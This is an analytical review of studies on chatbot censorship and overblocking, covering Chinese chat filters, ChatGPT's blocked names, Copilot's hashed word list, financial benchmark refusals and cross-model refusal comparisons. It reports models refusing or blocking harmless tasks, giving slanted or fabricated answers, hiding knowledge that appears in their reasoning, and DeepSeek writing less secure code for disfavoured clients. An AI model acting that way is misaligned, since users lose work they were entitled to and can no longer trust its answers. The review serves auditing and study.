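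Counting a query as blocked if any of its five runs was blocked gives a higher figure than counting blocked runs. Baidu-Chat blocked 78 percent of the queries at least once, but only 504 of its 1,200 runs, or 42 percent, ended in a block. For DeepSeek, the figures are 37 percent of queries and 19 percent of runs. An auditor who had run each query only once would have reported roughly half as much blocking at both services.

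The researchers chose the questions to provoke blocks, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. The percentages also can't measure overblocking, which would require a set of harmless questions for comparison.

The table leaves out refusals and slanted answers written by the model, so Doubao's low total doesn't mean that it censors least. When the researchers asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed, four of the five answers cited the official report and the rumoured affair. The fifth claimed that he hadn't been dismissed and that his departure was a normal rotation of officials. The study doesn't count that answer as a block because no filter intervened.

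### Steady input blocks and erratic output blocks

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input stage, it did so in all five runs. Qwen, for example, blocked 33 queries this way, 165 times in total. Output blocks were far less regular. Of 349 output-blocked queries, only 29 met an output block every time. (The 349 exceeds 240 because several services could block the same query.)

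The likely reason is that the question stays the same from run to run while the answer changes. Suppose that an output filter blocks every answer containing a certain name, without exception, and that the model mentions the name in 60 percent of its answers. The chance of five blocks in five runs is then

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078,

or about 8 percent. The observed share, 29 out of 349, is also about 8 percent. That match is a coincidence, since the true rates must differ from query to query, but it shows that a completely rigid filter can produce erratic refusals. An auditor who saw only the page might put them down to chance variation.

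The clearest example is the question "Who is the leader of China?" Qwen's server sent a short, accurate answer naming Xi Jinping and his position in the Communist Party, but the page showed a connection problem and a content warning instead. DeepSeek stopped its answers to this question in at least four of the five runs in each language. Ablove and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's blocks to Xi's name, which almost any correct answer must contain.

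A harmless question therefore seems to have been blocked because of a word in its answer. Under China's own standard for chatbots, they should answer questions about the country's political system, so this block is probably overblocking even by official criteria. The rule behind it is still likely to be deliberate, given how many rules about Xi researchers have found on Chinese search engines. A company might prefer a chatbot that never mentions Xi to one that occasionally says the wrong thing about him, in which case it would accept this block.

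However, the evidence about the name is circumstantial. The paper reports no control, such as a question on another topic whose answer happens to mention Xi. Kimi also blocked the question at the input stage in Simplified Chinese, although the question doesn't contain his name. Something in the wording must have triggered that block, though it didn't trigger one in Traditional Chinese.

### What five identical results are worth

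Five refusals in five runs look conclusive, but the sample is small. If a service refuses a query with probability *p* each time and the runs are independent, the chance of five refusals is *p*⁵. The lowest rate that is still compatible with the result, using a one-sided 95 percent bound, satisfies

*p*⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

A service that answers the question 45 percent of the time could therefore still refuse it five times in a row.

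Pooling the queries gives a much tighter bound. Qwen blocked the input in all 165 runs of 33 queries. The same calculation gives 0.05^(1/165) ≈ 0.98, so the average refusal rate for those queries was probably at least 98 percent. This again assumes independent runs. Spreading the runs over several days makes that assumption more plausible, but they all fell within about a week, and a company could have changed its rules the week after.

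Even a refusal rate close to 100 percent doesn't prove that a filter is responsible. Larsen sent harmful requests five times each to models with no filter around them, using the highest of four randomness settings. The decision varied for 13 to 24 percent of the requests, depending on the model, so at least three quarters got the same decision every time. If a filter always gives five identical refusals and a trained model gives them 80 percent of the time, then seeing five identical refusals favors a filter by a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

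The five Chinese services suggest a higher ratio. None of their model-written refusals was consistent, and the queries that drew them did so in three runs out of five on average. A model that refuses 60 percent of the time has a 0.078 probability of refusing all five times, which would make the ratio about 13. The right figure depends on how firmly the company trained its model on the subject, which an outside auditor doesn't know. The filter code is much better evidence than any number of repetitions.

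### Words or subjects

To find out what triggered the input filters, the researchers reduced each blocked query to its key terms. A program picked out names of people, places and other entities, and the experts chose terms for the 27 percent of queries in which it found none. The researchers then sent every combination of these terms without the rest of the sentence. At least one combination from each input-blocked query triggered the block.

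This fits a keyword filter like those on Chinese search engines, but it isn't strong evidence for one. A classifier that recognises subjects would probably react the same way, because "Tiananmen Square" and "1989" identify the subject even without "What happened in". The paper reports no test of the same terms in a harmless sentence, such as "The hotel near Tiananmen Square sold 1989 breakfasts."

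Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions at input in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. A filter that recognised subjects equally well in every language should have blocked the same questions in all three versions. Separate word lists for Chinese and English would easily explain the difference. Software can convert most Traditional characters to Simplified ones and check both against one Chinese list, but someone has to write the English list separately.

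A classifier that works less well in English could produce the same pattern, as could a decision to restrict different subjects for different readers. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered both in full in Chinese. That is hard to explain if the aim was to keep those disputes from Chinese readers. Perhaps the model's Chinese answers were closer to the official position, or perhaps nobody had compared the English and Chinese rules.

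Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi all blocked questions in both scripts about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what "May 35th" means. "May 35th" is a coded way of writing June 4, the date of the 1989 crackdown. An impossible date doesn't fall under a general policy against violence or crime, and the expression has hardly any other use. Whether the companies put it on a blocklist or a classifier learned to block it, these blocks are the study's best evidence of deliberate topic suppression.

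### What a filter code proves

A filter code proves that a company had installed a rule and that something in the request or the answer triggered it. It doesn't prove that the rule was political, or that this question was its target. Alibaba Cloud's developer guide illustrates its filter with a request for a plan to rob a bank, which returns "data_inspection_failed", the same code Qwen sent for the answer about mass surveillance. OpenAI also uses the label "content_filter" for answers its filters remove. According to Kimi's *Error codes*, that company's code for developers can refer to either the input or the output, so it doesn't even identify the stage.

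The filter may record far more than users see. Alibaba Cloud lists labels for political figures, weapons, gambling, superstition, five religions and words from a custom dictionary, most of them with a confidence score from 0 to 100. The list is for its developer platform, and the chat site may work differently. But if Qwen's site used similar labels, "political figure" could explain the block on the leader question even if nobody had considered that particular question. The error messages in the guide include neither the label nor the score.

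The same code may now also come from a different kind of filter. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that checks a user's request and a version that checks the answer as the model writes it. Alibaba Cloud now recommends filters based on this classifier. The developers trained it on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that it wouldn't treat a word like "make" as dangerous. An auditor who receives Alibaba's code today therefore has less reason to assume that a word list produced it than in March 2025.

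The report defines the classifier's "Politically Sensitive Topics" category as deliberately spreading demonstrable falsehoods about governments, history or public figures, so correctly naming China's leader wouldn't qualify. However, the developers' private test set suggests that they apply the category more broadly than that. On the set's Chinese political requests, Meta's safety filter LlamaGuard 3 scored 19.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, while the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 in its strict mode. Language can't be the main reason for LlamaGuard's low score, because it scored 70.3 on a Chinese translation of a general safety test. The political test probably labels as harmful many requests that an ordinary safety filter would allow.

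### Where and when the results apply

The researchers accessed the services from the United States, and shorter tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found similarly consistent input blocks. The filters therefore affected people whom China's rules for public AI services don't cover. As with Amazon's shared lists, this doesn't show that anyone chose the restrictions for those users.

The services changed during the study. Baidu-Chat, for example, began to offer DeepSeek's models, which put the same models behind another company's filters. DeepSeek and Kimi have since replaced the models the researchers tested, so the March 2025 counts no longer describe what users encounter.

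These services still stop some answers from newer models. Kimi lists a safety block for requests "considered high risk" alongside errors for its K3.1 Pro model. In AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026), testers asked nine models about feminism in China on November 17, 2026, and twice saw text appear and then vanish. In one case, they had asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. It had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarise them before the text vanished.

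## Unrelated tasks stopped by a name or a word: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Kimi

The filter codes of the Chinese chat services show that a rule exists but not why. OpenAI later partly explained one of its own rules. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the chat ended if the name appeared anywhere in the request, and the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, caused the same error. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists three more: the Australian mayor Brian Hood, the television presenter David Faber and the Italian regulator Guido Scorza. The article notes that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

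Zittrain investigated his own case in an essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). He co-founded the center, but when he asked ChatGPT who had founded it, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out. When he pressed it, it began again and then broke off. It could write his name if it included his middle initial. Without the initial, it sometimes stopped just before the name and sometimes a few syllables into it, which suggests that a separate filter was checking the answer as the model wrote it. Ars Technica found that the names caused no errors on OpenAI's developer interface, so the filter was apparently part of the ChatGPT service.

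Zittrain's name with and without the middle initial makes a very good minimal pair. Both versions refer to the same man, so a restriction on him as a subject should have caught both. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), a legal paper, describes this kind of filter, which looks for an exact match with the person's full name, as a rudimentary way to honour a request for erasure.

### Why OpenAI blocked the names

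Before OpenAI commented, people guessed at the reason from the name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports speculation that somebody had asked for deletion under European data-protection law, and mentions the Rothschild heir David Mayer de Rothschild. Another candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester who had died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used the professor's name as an alias, which led to frozen payments and thwarted travel plans for the professor. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the block, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, a reprinted New York Times article.

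OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection. The company had removed the block by December 3. ChatGPT's own answers did not explain the block. The Independent got a vague list of possible causes, including "data biases", and in the exchange that Deccan Herald prints, the reply was that ChatGPT could normally mention any name. If the filter is separate from the model, there is no particular reason for the model's answers to reflect what the filter does.

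The other five names stayed blocked. OpenAI told Zittrain that it omits a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model persistently makes things up about the person. The filter was a patch from early 2023 that the company had hardly changed since. Zittrain had never complained, but OpenAI added him to the list after it spot-checked what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors around 2023 and found fabrications about him.

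OpenAI would not discuss the other names, so the reasons for blocking them are inferred. Hood had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley and a newspaper article to support it. Scorza had publicised his request to be left out. Nobody has offered a comparable explanation for Faber. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica was only speculating when it claimed to know why OpenAI blocked these names. The Ars Technica reporter replied that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood. OpenAI's later statement to Zittrain supports the reporter's account of the filter's general purpose, but it doesn't establish why each person is on the list.

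Some of the people affected disagree about the motive. The cartoonist Ted Rall complained in the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT had libelled him, and in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* he claims that OpenAI then blocked his name in retaliation. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, sees the blocking as a default response to errors that could be expensive, not as a conspiracy.

Rall's own case can't show whether OpenAI blocks names to punish critics or to avoid lawsuits, since either motive could lead it to block someone who threatens to sue. OpenAI seems to have had little reason to punish Zittrain, who directs a library whose data project it supports. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, yet ChatGPT still wrote his name when Ars Technica tested it. Both cases count against retaliation, but Walters's case also counts against the theory that OpenAI blocks the name of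 everyone it has defamed.

The blocks lasted well beyond the publicity. Rall reported his block in about April 2025, and on April 25, 2025, the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that ChatGPT still would not name Turley. OpenAI had told Zittrain that it meant to build something more refined, but it is unclear whether it has.

Whether the block was deliberate depends on the name. OpenAI seems not to have intended to block "David Mayer". It deliberately blocked "Jonathan Zittrain" to stop false statements about him, but the filter also removed him from a true list of founders. The Zittrain case is close to collateral censorship, though the pressure came from defamation law rather than political control.

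An older American filter, in GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, had a much longer list. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, recovered 1,170 words that Copilot would neither respond to nor write. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, scrambled codes that a researcher can identify by scrambling likely words the same way and looking for matches. NYU Tandon's *Banned* reports that the list contained offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal". Because it included both "Israel" and "Palestine", the list looks more like an attempt to avoid politics than to take a side, and Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment. In a later discussion thread, *Copilot stops working on gender*, users complained that the assistant stopped on code containing "gender" or "sex".

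### Financial questions and a quotation from Xi

An unrelated mention can also come from a document that the user has never read closely. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested twenty models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports, on topics such as total revenue, cash flow and a company's legal form. For each question, a program picked the five most relevant passages of the report and sent the same passages to every model along with the question.

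Eight of the models came from Chinese companies, for a total of 23,736 attempts (8 × 2,967). The other twelve models refused nothing. The table shows every refusal on the Chinese companies' own interfaces.

| Company in the question | Sensitive content in its report | DeepSeek (each of three runs) | Kimi K2.6 | GLM 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kweichow Moutai (China) | Quotation from a speech by Xi Jinping | 5 | 8 | 0 |
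| Industrial Bank (China) | None identified; the bank is state-owned | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ralph Lauren (US) | Business disruption from protests in Hong Kong | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nintendo (Japan) | None found | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| PTT (Thailand) | None found | 0 | 0 | 1 |

DeepSeek's interface returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for the same five Moutai questions in all three runs. Spörer lists the runs as three models, R1, V3.1 and V3.2, but the last two used the same undated model name, so they may have been two runs of the same model. Their answers differed on 1,527 of the 2,967 questions, but their refusals were identical. This suggests a filter that reads the request, as do the steady input blocks on the chat sites.

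The design also rules out the company's name as the trigger. Every question began with the company's name, and the benchmark has about six questions per report. Kimi refused eight questions about Moutai, so there must be at least two Moutai reports and around twelve questions. DeepSeek answered all but five of them, although "Kweichow Moutai" appeared in every one, so something in the retrieved passages must have triggered the refusals.

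Xi's name is the obvious candidate for the trigger, but Spörer inferred this from reading the passages and reports no test of the same question without the quotation. The Ralph Lauren evidence is a little better because two companies' filters, Moonshot's and Zhipu's, independently stopped questions about a clothing firm whose report mentions the protests in passing. DeepSeek answered those questions. GLM 5 answered the Moutai questions, though about 150 of its requests went through an intermediary and the Moutai ones may have been among them. These differences fit what researchers found on older Chinese platforms, where each company wrote its own rules about broadly similar subjects.

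Spörer calls the six Nintendo refusals apparent false positives. That is probably right, but a person looking for political content could easily miss what a filter matched. For example, Weibo restricted DoughBoy because of three letters in the middle of his name. Each report usually has six questions, so if all six refusals concern a single report, the trigger could be in the company name and year that those questions share. Sending the questions again with another company's name in front would be an easy way to test this.

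### The same questions through an intermediary

All 20 refusals by Kimi K2.6 happened on the interface of its maker, Moonshot, which rejected the requests as "high risk". Spörer then sent the identical requests through NanoGPT, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, and Kimi answered all 20. According to Spörer, NanoGPT used the same Moonshot backend, so the refusals came from a filter on Moonshot's interface rather than from the model itself.

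There is a possible objection. Spörer retested only questions that Kimi had refused, and its output varies from run to run. Suppose Moonshot's interface refused 0.8 percent of requests purely at random. A second attempt at 20 refused requests would then probably succeed every time, whatever the route:

0.992²⁰ ≈ 0.85.

The paper doesn't report repeating the 20 requests on Moonshot's own interface, which would have been the proper control. Still, the route is a far better explanation than chance, because random refusals would not have fallen on only four companies, with eight on Moutai alone.

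This weakens some of the benchmark's other results. Spörer reached GLM-4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 only through intermediaries, and none of them refused anything. As Spörer points out, the lack of refusals doesn't show that the companies' own interfaces would have let the questions through.

An auditor also cannot assume that developer interfaces are unfiltered. OpenAI's developer interface produced the names that ChatGPT would not, but in Moonshot's case the filter was in the company's own developer interface.

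### What 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts mean

Spörer's headline figure is 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08 percent. DeepSeek made 15 of them and GLM 5 made three. The figure excludes Kimi's 20 refusals because the benchmark kept the answers that came through NanoGPT.

The denominator also includes thousands of requests that may never have met a Chinese company's filter. A fairer rate counts only the companies' own interfaces. DeepSeek received 8,901 requests and GLM 5 about 2,817. Moonshot's interface answered 2,593 requests and refused 20. Together that gives

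(15 + 3 + 20) / (8,901 + 2,817 + 2,613) = 38 / 14,331 ≈ 0.27 percent.

This is more than three times the headline rate but still small, and neither figure shows how often a particular user would be refused. Someone who studies European carmakers might never see a refusal. If the benchmark contains exactly two Moutai reports, an analyst asking DeepSeek about them would have lost five of about twelve answers, or roughly 40 percent.

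The average therefore depends mostly on which companies are in the sample. A benchmark of Chinese state-owned firms, whose reports presumably quote Xi more often, would probably produce a much higher rate with the same filters. The 38 refusals are also not independent pieces of evidence, because they concern five companies and fifteen of them come from asking the same five questions three times.

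A low overall rate doesn't make deliberate suppression less likely, because financial questions would rarely trigger either a narrow rule about one politician or a badly written rule about something else. The concentration is more informative, because technical failures should have been scattered across the 495 reports and affected some of the twelve non-Chinese models too.

### Less secure code for Tibet

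A sensitive word can change an answer without stopping it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether such words affect the quality of the code DeepSeek writes. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about insecure code, but it published enough of its method for readers to assess the main claims.

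The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and put a short description of the client in the system prompt. The model might learn, for example, that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They tested 121 such descriptions, including one with no added details, and sent each combination five times. That made

121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250

requests per model. Another language model scored the code for security flaws. On 85 responses that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

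DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt gave the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is about eight percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent.

Each description had only 50 × 5 = 250 responses, so 27.2 percent is 68 of them. If the baseline also rests on 250 responses and all of them are independent, the standard error of the difference is

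√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038.

The observed difference of 0.082 is about 2.2 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time, so one would expect three or four such gaps among 120 comparisons with the baseline. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence on its own. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several descriptions, including mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs, but doesn't describe any correction for the number of comparisons.

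The refusals are much harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike had downloaded the model and ran it without the filters of DeepSeek's app or developer interface, so the refusals must come from the model's training. Before some of them, the model wrote in its reasoning that Falun Gong was a sensitive group and that helping it might be against policies. It then planned the code in detail, so it evidently had the knowledge to do the task, but it ended with a stock apology.

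CrowdStrike suspects that the insecure code, unlike the refusals, is an accident. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained a model specifically to write bad code. Chinese law gives the company a reason to train its models to follow official values, and that training may have led the model to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with bad things in general. The words would then make the model behave worse even in a programming task. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad and unintended effects.

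That is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it and says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Its list of descriptions includes a client "run by the Islamic State", but the report gives no separate result for it. If the code for that client was just as insecure, the cause would more likely be general caution about dangerous clients than anything specific to Chinese politics.

### An irrelevant mention and a deliberate choice of word

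These cases help fill in the two-by-two test of word and subject because the task is unrelated to the suspected subject. If a system stops anyway, it is reacting to the mention rather than the task. But different systems can react to a mention for different reasons.

ChatGPT's filter matched a name regardless of whom it referred to, much as Amazon's filter apparently matched "oracle" in software manuals. The Moutai refusals don't show that DeepSeek's filter works the same way. The passage quoted Xi, so a classifier that recognises speeches by political leaders could have identified it correctly and still blocked a question about revenue. To tell a word list from such a classifier, an auditor could test one version that keeps the quotation but attributes it to "the General Secretary", and another that keeps Xi's name but replaces the quotation with something trivial. A word list should block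 only the second version.

The Falun Gong requests differ from the other cases because the mention was partly relevant. It didn't change the coding task, but it identified whom the model would be helping, and the model's reasoning took this into account. DeepSeek may well have wanted its model to refuse to assist a banned movement, in which case these refusals were not overblocking. A better test of the word alone would be to request code that sorts a list of book titles, one of which contains "Falun Gong".

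Identifying the word that triggers a block doesn't show why a company blocked it. Someone at OpenAI chose to block "Jonathan Zittrain", and if DeepSeek uses a word list, someone there probably chose to block Xi's name. Neither choice was aimed at a list of founders or a question about a liquor company's revenue. In both cases, the user sees a chatbot fail because of a name. Other evidence helps distinguish the two cases. OpenAI explained its filter to Zittrain, and Chinese companies work under published rules about political content.

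## Chinese and foreign models compared: censorship, training data or ignorance

If China's rules on political content cause its chatbots to refuse questions, models built elsewhere should answer more of the same questions. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested this on four Chinese and five American models and found that the Chinese models answered far fewer. The rules may not explain the whole gap, because the Chinese models may also have learned from censored text or know less about some of the subjects.

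### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu wrote their 145 questions in June 2023, all in the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, organisation or other subject. They drew the subjects from three sources: events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. None of these sources depends on what chatbots refuse, which made it harder to fill the test with questions already known to get refusals.

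The researchers queried the models through programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps. They asked each model all 145 questions in each of 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time. This produced 14,500 answers per model in each language, though fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". The table gives the results for questions in Simplified Chinese, with ranges where the researchers tried several randomness settings.

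| Model | Origin | Refused (%) | Completely inaccurate (%) | Average length without refusals (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60 | 8 | 337 |
| DeepSeek | China | 36 | 21–23 | 386–425 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32 | 18 | 244–251 |
| ChatGLM | China | 10 | 9 | 447 |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | US | 3 | Not measured | 328 |
| GPT-4 | US | 2 | 10–11 | 382–390 |
| Llama 2 | US | 1 | Not measured | 318 |
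| GPT-3.5 | US | 0 | 6–7 | 513–518 |
| GPT-4o | US | 0 | 8 | 965–998 |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one. The paper's significance tests treat the questions as the sample, but a claim about origin depends more on how many developers the study covers. The four Chinese models come from four developers, while the five American ones all go back to OpenAI or Meta. If origin made no difference, the two American developers would still have the lowest refusal rates of the six with probability

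1 / 15 ≈ 0.067,

because there are 15 ways to choose two developers out of six. The size of the gap makes chance less plausible than that, but more than 100,000 answers don't make the comparison as conclusive as they seem to.

The results on length are much weaker. Excluding refusals, the Chinese models' answers averaged about 360 characters and the American models' about 505. Most of that difference comes from GPT-4o, and without it the American average falls to about 387.

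Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. In their supplement, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot did significantly worse than GPT-3.5, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did not.

BaiChuan's low figure is partly a result of refusing so much. It refused 60 percent of the questions and got only 8 percent completely wrong, so most refusals evidently didn't count as wrong answers. If none did, and the 8 percent is a share of all responses, BaiChuan got

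8.3 / (100 − 60.2) ≈ 21 percent

of its actual answers completely wrong. An auditor who looked only at the accuracy column would have thought it about as reliable as GPT-4o.

### Less sensitive questions and English questions

Chinese developers might have had less money, less expertise or customers with different wishes. Such differences should affect answers on every subject, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. These concern subjects that the authorities allow people to discuss, or on which they publicise an official view, such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution, China's charity law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap in refusals was much smaller on these questions, which is good evidence against a general lack of ability.

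This result is weaker evidence against censored training text as the explanation. After choosing the 30 subjects, the researchers checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about them. The training data of a model trained mostly on the Chinese web would therefore have included plenty of text about these subjects and probably much less about the other 115. Such a model could show the same pattern even if its developer had never restricted anything.

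Pan and Xu also compared each model's answers in Chinese and English. A model relies more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so if censored text caused the refusals, the same model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The American models had also learned from Chinese web pages, yet none refused more than 3 percent of the questions in Chinese.

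As Pan and Xu acknowledge, neither comparison rules out that training data explains part of the difference. What a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another, and the Chinese models probably learned from a larger share of Chinese text than the foreign ones.

The tested models are also old. Seven of the nine date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o from 2025. ChatGLM's age is useful, though, because the tested version came out before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. It refused far less than the other three Chinese models, which would make sense if the rules caused the later refusals. But it is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may explain the difference.

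The study wasn't designed to measure overblocking, since even its less sensitive questions are nearly all political. The researchers do describe one likely case, in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason, but they don't report testing this.

### How censored text can slant a model

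A language model learns which words are likely to follow which. If censors delete critical posts while newspapers and websites reprint official articles, the official wording becomes a likely continuation in Chinese. A model trained on this text can then reproduce that wording even if no one at the company intended it to.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that about 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training data, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese documents, and were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government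 or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of them in the data.

The researchers then trained an American model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese text. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

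This experiment shows that state-scripted text can cause a slant. It can't show how much of a commercial model's slant comes from such text, because companies train their models differently and don't publish the details. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* points out that models now also retrieve text from the web. State media can therefore affect an answer without being in the training data.

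### The same question in two scripts

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta for this bias. They asked each question in Simplified characters and in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The two versions have the same wording and grammar, so they are close to a minimal pair. The questions covered 582 keywords from Chinese blocklists, 500 political prisoners and 65 topics chosen by the researchers, with 491 ordinary nouns as a control.

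Some answers differed starkly. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned some tense relations with the Han majority, but when asked in Traditional characters, it described mass detention and genocide.

To compare thousands of answers, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu's censored online encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. When they tested it on news articles, it was right 91 percent of the time, labelling 93 percent of the Chinese state media articles as censored and 87 percent of the *New York Times*'s Chinese articles as uncensored. But these publications also differ in style and vocabulary, so the 91 percent doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises censorship.

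If the classifier were only detecting mainland style, it should also label more of the Simplified than the Traditional answers about ordinary nouns as censored. It did so for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.2. For GPT-4o and both Gemini models, the difference appeared only on the sensitive subjects, so the classifier provides fairly clean evidence for those three of the seven models. It labelled almost none of the Simplified answers from Anthropic's two Claude models as censored, but a substantial share of their Traditional ones.

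Refusals don't fit the theory either. Noels and colleagues cited earlier work as showing that Western models avoided banned topics only in Simplified characters. In this study, five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters, with 9,835 total refusals in Traditional and 7,850 in Simplified. Ahmed and colleagues treated a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, but censored mainland text doesn't readily explain extra refusals in the script used in Taiwan. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, which suggests that ordinary safety training caused many of them.

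Comparing a model's answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese may underestimate the influence of censored text, because that text can affect the Traditional answers too. When Waight and colleagues trained their model on scripted news in Simplified characters, the effect spilled over into Traditional Chinese more than into any other language they tested.

The two-script study is compatible with Pan and Xu's results, because it left out Chinese models and looked mainly at slant, while Pan and Xu's strongest evidence concerns refusals. Censored text may slant many companies' models in Chinese, and Chinese developers may also add refusals of their own. But the two-script study's findings do mean that American models aren't a neutral standard for judging Chinese ones.

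Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, later repeated their audits on current models and found that every one still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. In a separate ranking of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Shared training text could explain why all the models' answers change with the language, but DeepSeek's top ranking in English probably also reflects its own data or training.

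### What a model knows and doesn't say

Pan and Xu's program counted "I do not know" as a refusal, but some of their questions are obscure, such as one about a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu, in Xiamen. If a model's training data did not mention Pantu, "I do not know" could be an accurate answer.

Ignorance doesn't explain the overall pattern well, though. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, including the 1989 Tiananmen protests. It refused less often on local protests and similar events, most of which are much less well known. Some wrong answers are harder to interpret. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat such fabrications as a sign of censorship because correct information is withheld, but they acknowledge that a model with little information about a subject may also make things up.

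Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show that it knows the answer. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) compiled 90 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, and more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, but occasionally gave correct ones. A model is unlikely to guess specific, correct details, so it probably learned them.

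The researchers conclude that the developers trained the models to suppress this knowledge. That is plausible, but a model trained on both official and independent accounts might also alternate between them without being trained to suppress either. The correct answers are therefore stronger evidence against ignorance than against biased training data. If a fact never appears in a model's answers, the model may lack it or may suppress it every time. The researchers also selected questions that Qwen3 answered badly, so their results don't show how common such falsehoods are.

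Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can also check the reasoning for signs of what the model knows. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers on 646 topics that had been the subject of censored articles in China. For 12 topics, the model gave no reasoning or answer, only an error or a blank. For another 72, or 11.1 percent, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. This never happened with 20 baseline topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

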